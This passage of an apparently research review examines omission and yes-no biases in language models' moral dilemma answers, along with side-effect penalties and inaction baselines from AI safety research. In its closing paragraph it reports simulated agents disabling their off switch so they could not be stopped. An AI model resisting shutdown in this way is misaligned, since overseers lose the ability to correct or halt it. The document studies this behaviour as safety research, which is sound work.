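| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
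| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model answering at random would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time, action in both 25% of the time, and the same outcome in both 50% of the time. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the same outcome less than 50% of the time. Their answers depended more on whether events were already under way than on what would happen to the people affected.

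Ten of the thirteen models chose inaction in both versions more often than they acted in both. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly did the opposite. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also leaned slightly towards acting, but the differences are too small to be reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a moderate rate of omission bias and almost no action bias.

The result for GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, in which it was one of the four models that almost always chose the altruistic option when this meant doing nothing. The studies used different dilemmas and instructions, and OpenAI has released several versions of the model under the same name. The conflict suggests that omission bias depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, and that they can predict little about a model's behavior elsewhere from a single rate.

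OMIT had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether 17.9% reflects more or less bias than a typical person would show. People might also be inconsistent on dilemmas this difficult.

### Why close decisions matter

Selecting pairs on which the moral theories disagree raised the rates of omission bias considerably. For the eight main models, the rate averaged about 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all 657, and 12% on a sample of the rejected pairs. For the five additional models, the corresponding rates were 16.6%, 7.5% and 5.7%. The figures in the table therefore apply to difficult cases, and the rates for ordinary requests for advice may be much lower.

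Simpler ways of choosing dilemmas worked less well. The longest dilemmas did not produce reliably more omission bias than a random sample, and those with the most kinds of harm produced only slightly more.

The same preference for inaction can produce many inconsistent answers when decisions are close and none when respondents have strong views about the outcome. Let *v* be how strongly a respondent prefers euthanasia for the injured deer (negative if the respondent opposes it), and let *b* be the extra weight the respondent gives to inaction. If the friend is waiting for permission, the respondent gives it only if *v* is greater than *b*. If the friend is about to go ahead, the respondent stops the friend only if *v* is less than −*b*. When *v* lies between −*b* and *b*, the respondent does nothing in both versions, and the two answers are inconsistent because they lead to opposite outcomes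 for the deer.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that changing a question's wording shifted models' answers most in dilemmas where they had no strong preference, and that the effect disappeared where they did. Huang concludes that a model can get a low bias score on a fixed set of dilemmas either because it is resistant to the bias or because it has strong preferences about those dilemmas.

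In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had a lower rate of omission bias. The rate fell from 55.0% to 29.8% for Gemma, from 49.1% to 11.0% for Llama, and from 27.4% to 16.5% for Qwen. The larger models may give less weight to inaction, or they may just have stronger preferences about the outcomes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) supports the second explanation, since it found that larger and newer models were more decisive about individual dilemmas. Users would get more consistent advice in either case, but a model that is only more decisive could still favour inaction in close decisions, where people are most likely to want advice.

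### Prompts meant to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the instructions with their eight main models. The table shows the average results.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Act in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
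| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved the rate of omission bias but also more than doubled the rate of action bias. In 517 cases, a model had originally chosen inaction in both versions. After reasoning, the model chose the same outcome in both versions in 52% of these cases, still chose inaction in both in 34%, and chose action in both in 14%. Much of the drop in omission bias therefore came from more consistent answers, but some of it came from replacing one inconsistency with the other.

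The effect of stating a principle varied even more between models. Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias rose from 49.1% to 89.6%, while the average for the other seven models fell from 27.3% to 10.9%, almost the same as with step-by-step reasoning (10.6%).

Surprisingly, imagining the reversed default made results much worse, even though this comparison should expose the inconsistency. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that first gives a tentative answer then rationalises it. Both prompts that made results worse asked for a tentative answer, while the prompt about principles did not. This explanation is plausible, but the prompts also differed in other ways. A better test would be to ask models to imagine the reversed default before giving any answer.

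The researchers think that reasoning helps when it leads a model to state a moral principle before it decides. Their count only partly supports this. Language about principles appeared in 60.7% of cases where the model became consistent, compared with 44.8% of cases where it still chose inaction both times. But it also appeared in 61.6% of cases where the model switched to choosing action both times. Stating a principle seems to move models away from inaction without reliably making them consistent.

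Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so results from step-by-step reasoning may be a better guide to their advice than results from immediate answers. However, a model may not reason even when its settings allow it. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of calls at its low-effort setting.

### Avoiding direct harm

A model may also choose inaction to avoid harming someone directly, as many people seem to do. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources and conflicts between humans, animals and robots. Without further instructions, nine models prioritized avoiding direct harm over reducing total harm.

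This default resembles omission bias, but CORDA can't separate the two. In its footbridge dilemma, a model that refuses to push the man both avoids direct harm and does nothing. CORDA has no matching version in which someone else will push him unless the model intervenes, so it doesn't show whether the model would act to prevent the push. The results of *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* are similarly ambiguous. Most models in that study usually gave a probability below 25% to the option that broke a moral rule, which may reflect respect for rules, a preference for inaction, or both.

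CORDA also counts any refusal or unreadable answer as a choice of whatever happens by default. Singh and colleagues defend this by arguing that inaction has foreseeable consequences too. That is reasonable when a model is in charge of a real decision, because a refusal then allows the default outcome to happen. But an answer in the wrong format is not a moral choice, and counting it as one can make a model look more inclined towards inaction than it is. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead repeated the request when ChatGPT or Claude declined to answer, and told the model to choose one of the options. This gives an answer for every dilemma but excludes refusals, a kind of inaction that users may encounter.

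Singh and colleagues then told the models which moral priorities to follow. All ten responded to the instructions, though several followed them inconsistently. Scores were higher for priorities that began with a ban on direct harm (mostly 0.87 to 0.99) than for those based on minimising total harm (0.72 to 0.93). The researchers infer that models recognise prohibitions more easily than they compare amounts of harm. But they warn that scores for different sets of priorities aren't comparable, so this inference needs better evidence. The results do show that a model's preference for avoiding direct harm is partly a default that instructions can change.

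### Newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons with reversed defaults came out in 2024 or 2025. Huang tested ten models in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. He was studying the yes-no bias, but he used dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues, some of which have both an act version and an omission version. He also asked for numerical ratings, which avoid the problem of a preference for the word "no".

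Each rating here is the acceptability of the option with the better balance of costs and benefits minus the acceptability of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model with omission bias should rate that option higher when it requires only an omission than when it requires an act. In a story about an endowment, all 23 configurations did so, by between 0.22 and 1.02 points. In a story about medicine, 14 rated the option higher as an omission, 8 rated it higher as an act and one rated it the same in both cases, with no difference larger than 0.26.

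Details of the endowment story other than inaction probably account for much of the strong omission bias it appears to show. Huang rewrote the omission version so that the main character has to sign a board resolution, which makes it an active decision. If inaction explained the omission version's higher ratings, this change should have lowered them to about the level of the original act version. In 17 of the 23 configurations, the ratings stayed closer to those for the omission version. Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception. With reasoning turned off, its rating fell from 0.43 for the omission to −0.46 for signing the resolution, close to the −0.50 it gave the original act.

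## What a model's repeated choice of inaction shows

Suppose a model says "no" when asked whether to have a friend kill an injured deer, and "no" again when asked whether to stop the friend from killing it. It has chosen inaction both times. The model may prefer inaction, tend to answer "no" regardless of the question, or be following a principle against doing harm. All three explanations fit these answers, but they predict different answers to other questions, so researchers can test them.

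### A preference for the word "no"

The story in 404 Media about the roommate who needs help also illustrates the yes-no bias. In one version, the question is whether you leave an important call to help her. In the other, it is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" means staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second. The default course is the same in both, so omission bias can't explain why a model would say "no" to both.

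OMIT can't separate omission bias from a bias towards "no", because "no" means doing nothing in every question. Lee and colleagues always mention "yes" before "no" in their instructions, so a model that favours the last option mentioned would also show a high rate of omission bias. Likewise, Gemini 2.0 Flash's high rate of action bias might only mean that it leans towards "yes".

The remedy is to ask about each version twice, once with "no" meaning inaction and once with "no" meaning an act. The table shows how often three invented models would choose inaction. All three mildly prefer the deer to die quickly. In addition, one is biased towards inaction, one towards the word "no", and one somewhat towards both.

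| If the driver does nothing | Question | Inaction only | Word only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer suffers | Will you tell your friend to do it? | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Deer dies quickly | Will you stop your friend? | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Deer suffers | Will you keep quiet? | 65% | 5% | 25% |
| Deer dies quickly | Will you let your friend go ahead? | 95% | 35% | 55% |

The top two rows contain the kind of question used in OMIT, and the three models look identical on them. The models average 80% inaction, 30 percentage points more than an unbiased model would, but these two rows don't show what causes the gap.

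The four rows together show how much each tendency contributes to a model's choices. For the model with some of each, the four rates average 60%, which is 10 points above 50%, so its pull towards inaction is 10 points. It chooses inaction 80% of the time when that means saying "no" and 40% of the time when that means saying "yes". Half of this difference, 20 points, is its pull towards "no". Similarly, it chooses inaction 75% of the time when that means the deer dies quickly and 45% of the time when that means the deer suffers. Half of this difference, 15 points, is its preference for the quick death.

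Real answers rarely add up this neatly, because a model that already chooses inaction 95% of the time can't choose it much more often. But the logic is sound, and Cheung and colleagues used it in their second study when they reworded their questions. They found both biases, so a bias toward answering "no" doesn't account for all of the inaction in the models they tested. Lee and colleagues didn't reword their questions, so we don't know how much of OMIT's rates comes from the word "no".

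### Word, position and verdict

Huang examined the yes-no bias itself, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models in 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action has the better balance of costs and benefits and the other follows a moral rule. Huang asked each model, in separate questions, whether it approved of the first course and whether it opposed that course. Consistent answers would be "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

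The basic measure is the share of cases with "yes" to both minus the share with "no" to both, so it runs from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91, answering "no" to nearly everything.

That figure comes from questions that listed "yes" before "no". With "no" listed first, the contrast shrank to about −0.48. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull towards whichever answer comes last. The estimate is weakened because Huang could read all the answers in only 43% of the matched sets of questions for this model.

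The same subtraction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OMIT gives only −0.17 (0.5% action in both versions minus 17.9% inaction in both). The pull towards "no" must have been far weaker there, unless a strong pull towards acting cancelled it out. It may have been weaker because OMIT asks what the agent will do, rather than whether the model approves or opposes, or because the model had firmer views about OMIT's dilemmas. In any case, subtracting Huang's figures would not correct OMIT's rates.

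A model's preference for "yes" could be a preference for the word or for affirming what the question asks. To separate the two, Huang replaced the answer words with neutral labels, for example telling the model to answer A for yes and B for no. He then swapped the labels, their order and the verb independently. A tendency to affirm remained after these swaps, and Huang calls it verdict attachment.

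Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, was the opposite case. Its basic contrast was −0.08, close enough to zero to be chance, so it would have passed an ordinary check with "approve" and "oppose". But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. With neutral labels, it tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. In ordinary yes-no questions, a pull towards the word "no" could have hidden this.

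The +0.42 also depends on how Huang reversed the question. When he rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer reliably different from zero. Its basic contrast grew to −0.35, a clear lean towards "no" that had not been apparent before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contrast barely changed (−0.96).

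Reasoning reduced some of these effects. For instance, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's contrast 0.70 closer to zero. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the rate of omission bias in OMIT, though part of that drop may have come from a weaker tendency to answer "no" rather than a weaker preference for inaction. But reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little reasoning.

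Letting the model answer in its own words is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Huang did this with 21 of the configurations and had two other models classify what each answer recommended. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. Huang then compared these answers with numerical ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. The median correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the two methods put the dilemmas in much the same order.

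None of these figures measures omission bias. Huang defines the two courses by their consequences and by moral rules, regardless of which one requires an act, and his experiment compares ways of answering. But the free-text method would suit OMIT well. Asking for free-text answers to both versions of each pair would remove the word "no" without removing any preference for inaction.

### Other effects of wording

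Labels can distort a model's moral choices even when no question uses "yes" or "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study in which Llama 2 decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The study measured nine preferences, including whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg renamed them "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

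They also found that the earlier study had spread the features of the scenarios unevenly between the two labels. If the option to stay on course appears more often as Case 1, a model that tends to choose "Case 1" regardless of its content will seem to favour inaction. This flaw would mislead researchers about any model that favours a label, not only about Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) may offer broader evidence of a pull towards "no". Braun asked five models about legal texts to test whether they share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey says. He concluded that, in English, the models favour "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

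His own counts don't support the conclusion about English. GPT-4o answered "no" to 1,977 of 3,394 questions when asked whether it agreed with a statement, and to 1,476 when asked whether it disagreed. With no bias towards either word, these counts should add up to 3,394. They add up to 3,453, which is less than 2% higher. For the other four models, the total is 20% to 30% too low, which means they said "yes" to both questions more often than "no" to both.

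Braun compared the number of times a model answered "no" when asked whether it disagreed with a statement to the number of times it rejected the statement when choosing between two named options. This comparison is mistaken because answering "no, I don't disagree" means accepting the statement. His counts do suggest that all five models rejected statements more often in yes-no questions than when they had two named options.

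### Refusing to act on principle

Even if wording plays no part and a model really does choose inaction in both versions, a principle could explain its choices. In one case, a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. In the reversed version, a colleague is about to do this, and the surgeon can stop him or let him go ahead.

A surgeon who cares only about the number of deaths will kill the patient in the first version and let the colleague do it in the second, so five people live both times. A surgeon who refuses to act in either version lets five people die in the first and one die in the second, so her choices are inconsistent if the only question is who should live.

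But she may not think that is the only question. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, the two versions differ in a way that matters. In the first, she would kill someone by acting, while in the second, someone else does the killing and five people would die if she stopped him. She can consistently believe that she must not kill one person to save five and that she needn't prevent one death when doing so would lead to five others.

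A harm weight gives the same result if she acts only when the benefit exceeds the weighted harm. In the first version, acting saves five people and kills one. In the second, it saves one but leads to five deaths.

| Harm weight | Kill one to save five? | Stop the colleague? | How OMIT would classify her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes (5 is more than 2 × 1) | No (1 is less than 2 × 5) | Same outcome in both versions |
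| 6 | No (5 is less than 6 × 1) | No (1 is less than 6 × 5) | Omission bias |

She applies the same rule throughout, and only its strictness changes. When the weight is higher, she looks inconsistent to anyone who judges her by outcomes.

Many defenders of the doctrine would want her to stop the colleague. They could say that the patient has a right not to be killed and the other five have no right to his organs, so stopping the killing wrongs nobody. The view that doing harm is worse than allowing it therefore permits inaction in both versions but doesn't require it. A model that chose inaction in both might be following a principle that few philosophers would accept in that form, but its choices would be consistent.

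So inaction in both versions is a mistake only if outcomes are all that matter. A change of answer because "no" came last or because the question said "oppose" is much harder to defend, since no moral theory makes the surgeon's duty depend on how the question is phrased.

When Lee and colleagues selected their dilemmas, they assumed that a role which applies its moral theory consistently should favour the same outcome in both versions. They therefore set aside any role that chose inaction twice when they looked for theories in conflict. This assumption is right for the utilitarian but doubtful for the Kantian, because they had told that role to judge actions by universal rules and not to appeal to consequences. They had also told the contractualist not to appeal to special permissions for the agent, which are a common reason for thinking that someone may stay out of a situation.

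### Telling principle from mere inaction

Some results look more like an aversion to causing harm than a dislike of acting. In the transplant dilemma that Singh and colleagues used, most models let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person. When saving five people meant pushing a bystander, nine of the ten models shifted towards inaction in more than half of their runs. Saving the five required an act with or without the push, so a preference for inaction alone wouldn't explain the shift.

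The models often refused to push someone to his death even when their instructions required it. Singh and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models which answers score badly, and that this training overrides the moral priorities in the instructions. That is probably part of the explanation. But a person with a firm principle would also disobey such an instruction, so disobedience alone doesn't show whether a model is acting on a principle or a trained reflex.

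Better tests would use cases in which the explanations make different predictions.

| Test | Pull towards "no" | Preference for inaction | Principle against doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword both questions so that "yes" means inaction | Acts in both | Inaction in both | Inaction in both |
| Use pairs in which acting harms nobody | Inaction in both | Inaction in both | Same outcome in both |
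| Make the harmful default a result of the agent's own earlier act | Inaction | Inaction | Acts to prevent the harm |
| Offer two acts, one of which harms someone more directly | No preference | No preference | Chooses the less direct harm |

Pairs of questions in which acting harms nobody could involve a traveller choosing their own holiday. In one version, a booking for the coast goes through unless the traveller switches it to the mountains, and in the other, a booking for the mountains goes through unless they switch it to the coast. A model that lets the booking stand both times can't be trying to avoid harming anyone. It might just have no preference between the coast and the mountains, so the question would have to give the traveller a mild reason to prefer one.

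OMIT already contains some material for the test involving an earlier act. In some of its pairs, a friend or an institution is about to do something, and in others the agent has scheduled it himself. Suppose someone has scheduled a message that will ruin a colleague's reputation. If he lets it go out in the morning, he is hardly just allowing harm, so a principle against doing harm should favor cancelling it, while a plain preference for inaction should not. However, his scheduling it is some evidence that he wants it sent, which favors leaving it alone. If models still cancelled more often in such pairs than when a friend was about to send the message, that would be fairly good evidence of a principle against doing harm.

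In the missile story, both options were acts, and people preferred the less direct one. A similar question for models would also leave out the option of inaction.

Lee and colleagues found that asking models to state a principle before answering lowered the average rate of omission bias. The prompt may have steered models away from the principles that would justify inaction, because it told them to state a position on the situation without mentioning any specific action verb from the question. Under that restriction, it is hard to express a rule against killing and much easier to say which outcome would be best. The lower rate is therefore not clear evidence against the models having chosen inaction on principle, even though stating a principle they already followed should have left their answers unchanged.

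Another approach, the CNI model, estimates sensitivity to norms separately from a general preference for inaction. *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (Wu and Deng, 2025) applied it to three language models using 12 scenarios based on real events. The inaction parameter, where 0.5 means no preference and higher values mean a preference for inaction, was 1 for Qwen-1.5-14B, 0.82 for Llama 3 8B and 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1.

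These large differences don't show which explanation is correct either. Qwen accepted none of the acts that a norm prohibited and about half of those that a norm required. Someone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help could give the same answers. Because "yes" always meant accepting the act, Qwen may also have favoured the word "no" and DeepSeek-R1 the word "yes".

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts the reasons models give in trolley dilemmas into those based on consequences and those based on duties or rules. More capable models relied more on duties when the two groups were the same size and more on consequences when one group was larger. This is sensible, since comparing numbers can't decide between equal groups. It also makes it doubtful that these models follow a fixed principle that forbids harm whatever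 the numbers.

A model can give a plausible reason for an answer it would have given anyway. A stricter test would be to take the principle a model states in one dilemma, work out what it implies for a dozen new dilemmas, and check whether the model's choices match.

### Whether a less biased model decides better

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question the aim of removing cognitive biases from language models. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well and that a model without them isn't thereby neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction stays on course, which isn't neutral, but neither is correcting the bias, because someone has to decide what the car should do.

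This argument is a good one when the inaction might rest on a principle. Training a model to choose the same outcome in both versions of the surgeon's dilemma means training it to reject one way of distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. A developer may have good reasons to do that, but they would be moral reasons, and a lower score on a test of bias isn't one.

A model could be perfectly consistent on OMIT and still give poor advice. If it left the deer to suffer in both versions of every such pair, it would have no omission bias, but most people would still consider it a poor adviser.

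Dentella and colleagues propose either removing cognitive biases or keeping those that work well in practice. They admit that the second option requires judging what counts as working well, which varies with the situation. The second option seems better for inaction, because a reluctance to intervene may be useful when a model knows little about the people involved, and harmful when the facts are clear and delay would make things worse.

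They extend their argument to the yes-no bias, where it is much weaker. A pull towards "no" doesn't protect anyone or express a moral view, and it makes the model give the same person opposite advice depending on how he phrases his question. Once the bias is removed, a model that said "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" does have to settle on one position, but a developer can require consistent answers to the two forms of the question without deciding which position the model should take.

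## Whether an inaction baseline encodes the asymmetry or justifies it

Designers of artificial agents have to make the difference between doing and allowing harm explicit. To make a robot avoid causing damage, they must specify what to compare its effects with, and an obvious choice is what would have happened if it had done nothing. This is the inaction baseline, and people in the vaccine experiments also seem to measure losses and gains from it. Once a designer has written the baseline into a formula, anyone can check exactly where a preference for inaction comes from.

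### Penalising side effects

Nobody can list everything a robot might damage on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore studied general penalties for disturbing the world. At each step, the agent receives

total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The distance measures how far the actual situation is from the baseline, and the designer chooses β to set how heavily side effects count. If a robot can reach a door slightly sooner by walking through a vase, the penalty should outweigh the small gain. But if the robot's task is to make an omelette, the penalty for breaking eggs should not outweigh the large reward for finishing.

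Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one way of measuring the distance, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after taking an action and after doing nothing, and the penalty grows with the differences. If breaking the vase lowers the robot's best possible score on one goal from 10 to 0 and leaves its best possible score on another at 8, the differences add up to 10. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if its designers have specified the wrong one.

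Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with attainable-utility penalties took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have changed that state. With the inaction baseline, they left the dish alone, because the person would have eaten the sushi if they had done nothing. Agents with the starting-state baseline have something like status quo bias, since they will act to stop the world from changing.

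The inaction baseline has its own fault. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if they had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step, given its earlier actions. They also made the penalty cover delayed effects, so that an agent is penalized when it puts a vase on the belt rather than when the vase breaks. None of the agents with this stepwise baseline put the vase back.

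In Jason Hanna's poisoned teapot case, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for putting poison in the pot. After that, silence is the baseline and brings no further penalty, while warning the drinker changes what happens and may bring a new one. If the baseline were instead the agent's never having done anything, the drinker's death would count as a departure from it, and the agent would have a reason to prevent the death. But that is the baseline that made agents put the vase back. Neither version distinguishes between undoing harm the agent has caused and undoing good it has done.

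With either version, an agent that never does anything stays at the baseline and is never penalized. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps this feature. Its method measures actions against a designated baseline action, but adjusts the weight on the penalty as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance. This adjustment is meant to guarantee a long-run limit on how often bad outcomes occur.

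### Measuring harm from a default

A side-effect penalty can count changes that hurt nobody. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm itself, starting from the common philosophical view that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They compare the person's actual well-being with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

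harm = max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the formula averages over the possibilities, weighted by probability.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. In the table, the default is no treatment.

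| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Saved (would have died untreated) | 30 | 40 |
| Killed (would have lived untreated) | 0 | 10 |
| Saved minus killed | 30 | 30 |
| Saved minus twice the number killed | 30 | 20 |

The two treatments have the same recovery rate, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty of λ × harm from the expected outcome, which gives harm a total weight of 1 + λ. The last row of the table uses a weight of 2.

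Richens and colleagues think doctors systematically favour treatment 1. This preference does no damage as a tie-breaker, but a patient choosing beforehand has a 20% chance of dying either way, so it is hard to see what she gains from it. A harm weight of 2 can also lead the agent to choose the treatment with more deaths. If treatment 2 cured 86% and killed 14%, then out of every 100 patients it would save 43 who would otherwise have died and kill 7 who would have lived, for a score of 43 − (2 × 7) = 29. The agent would still choose treatment 1, which scores 30, although six more patients in every 100 would die.

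In practice, giving extra weight to harm can sacrifice much less benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit to patients by only 2%. Even a harm weight of 101 lowered the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day.

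They also give a good reason for having some baseline. Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. An assistant that dislikes all risk will shrink or cancel her investment rather than make a trade certain to earn her an extra $10, because it treats every swing in the market as something to reduce. An assistant that avoids only the losses it causes, measured against leaving her investment alone, never lowers her expected return. Alice may well want an assistant that can distinguish its own effects from the market's.

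If the default action is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing can't cause harm by this definition, because the actual outcome is the same as the outcome it is compared with. Ben scores zero for leaving the heater off, however much he wants the seedlings to die. This result follows from the formula alone, without any moral argument.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern avoid this result in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) by using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an agent harms someone if its choice leaves that person below the default level when an alternative would have left them better off. Ben can then count as harming his rival if the default is the rival's well-being with the seedlings alive, but not if it is the rival's well-being after the frost. Inaction no longer automatically counts as zero harm, but whether Ben does harm now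 depends on the default, which the definition takes as given. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern accept that the right default depends on the context.

Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is too hard to compute except in simple cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern expect that the models people need for questions about harm will usually be small. Ease of computation matters to engineers, but even a definition that was easy to compute would need a default.

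### Where the asymmetry comes from

A small model shows which part of the formula produces the preference for inaction. Suppose acting saves *r* people and kills one, and the agent multiplies harm by a weight *w*, where *r* and *w* are both at least 1. Doing nothing scores zero and acting scores *r* − *w*, so the agent acts only if *r* is greater than *w*.

In the reversed version, the *r* people will live and the one will die unless the agent intervenes. Acting saves one person and kills *r*, for a score of 1 − *wr*. The agent acts only if *wr* is less than 1, which is impossible when *w* and *r* are both at least 1, so it never intervenes here. Ignoring ties, it chooses inaction in both versions exactly when *w* is greater than *r*.

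This is why the surgeon killing one person to save five patients looked consistent with a harm weight of 2 but not with a weight of 6.

Near-ties produce the pattern most easily. A 60% chance of saving two people gives an *r* of 1.2, where even an agent with a harm weight of 1.5 chooses inaction both times. The same agent would act at *r* = 5. A high rate of inaction on contested dilemmas like OMIT's can therefore come from a fairly small harm weight.

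With *w* = 1, the asymmetry disappears. The agent acts in the original version whenever *r* is greater than 1 and does nothing in the reversed version, so it saves the larger group both times. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected well-being between an action and the default. Measuring from a baseline subtracts the same number from every option, so it can't change which option is best. An inaction baseline alone therefore doesn't encode omission bias. The bias arises when the agent gives harm extra weight, and the baseline then determines which outcomes count as harm.

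Side-effect penalties work slightly differently. If an agent's task is to save as many lives as possible and intervening carries a fixed penalty, the agent acts in the original version only if *r* − 1 is greater than the penalty. Any penalty above zero produces some inaction in both versions, even though the penalty counts good and bad changes alike. But a fixed penalty matters less as the numbers grow. A penalty equal to three lives would stop an agent from killing one person to save three, but not from killing 100 to save 300. An agent with a harm weight would make the same choice at both scales. Human judgments look more like a harm weight, since participants in the study by Nelkin and colleagues answered much the same when the numbers grew in proportion.

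Anyone defending a harm weight above 1 needs a reason other than the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it, because critics dispute that intuition. The reason also has to explain why the agent should measure harm from inaction.

### What belongs to people

Quinn and Woollard argue that people's bodies and property would not really be their own without special protection from harm. If they are right, a harm that takes something from its owner deserves extra weight, whatever people feel about acts and omissions.

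What a person has a claim to can differ from what they would get if the agent did nothing. By the inaction baseline, the man who phones his accountant to stop a payment to poor villagers harms them, yet Woollard would say he has only refused to help. Richens and colleagues describe the opposite case. If Bob has paid a shop for a set of golf clubs and the clerk, Alice, doesn't hand them over, she harms him by doing nothing, because the clubs are his. She doesn't harm him if she is just an acquaintance who decides not to buy him a set.

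A baseline drawn from claims would thus compare each person's situation with what they are entitled to. This baseline matches inaction when strangers meet and neither owes the other anything, which covers a lot of ordinary life. It gives no reason to prefer inaction when acting takes nothing from anyone, as when a traveller changes his own holiday booking. It gives only a doubtful reason when the same person is at risk whether or not someone acts, as with a vaccine. A child's claim to her own body might count against an injection, but hardly against a lower risk of death. A designer also cannot use this baseline to decide whether *w* should be 2 or 6.

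### Not knowing what interfering will do

A machine that doesn't understand its surroundings may do better to leave them alone. For example, a robot that doesn't know why someone put a vase on a table has a good reason to walk round it. People have usually arranged their rooms, files and schedules on purpose, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. Krakovna and colleagues mention a method by Rohin Shah and others that relies on this assumption.

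Ignorance doesn't by itself justify a harm weight, though, because probabilities can already account for it. Suppose an agent predicts that killing one person will save five, but such predictions are right only 15% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is 0.75, less than the one life lost, so the agent should do nothing even with *w* = 1. Adding a harm weight for ignorance to accurate probabilities would count the same uncertainty twice.

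A harm weight makes more sense when the agent can't correct its own errors. If the agent predicts harms accurately but always expects benefits twice as large as the real ones, a harm weight of 2 cancels the mistake. Correcting for such errors is the most natural defense of a method like that of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, in which experience sets the weight. But the right weight would then fall as the agent's predictions improved, so it would be odd to call it a moral truth about harm.

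Designers also have a special reason to be cautious with machines, because they may have given a machine the wrong goal. In one of the simulated worlds, the agent could disable its off switch to keep anyone from stopping it before it finished. With the inaction baseline, some agents that were penalized only for reducing their options disabled the switch. Agents that were penalized for any change in what they could achieve, including an increase, left it alone. Here a preference for inaction helps people keep control of a machine that may have the wrong goal.

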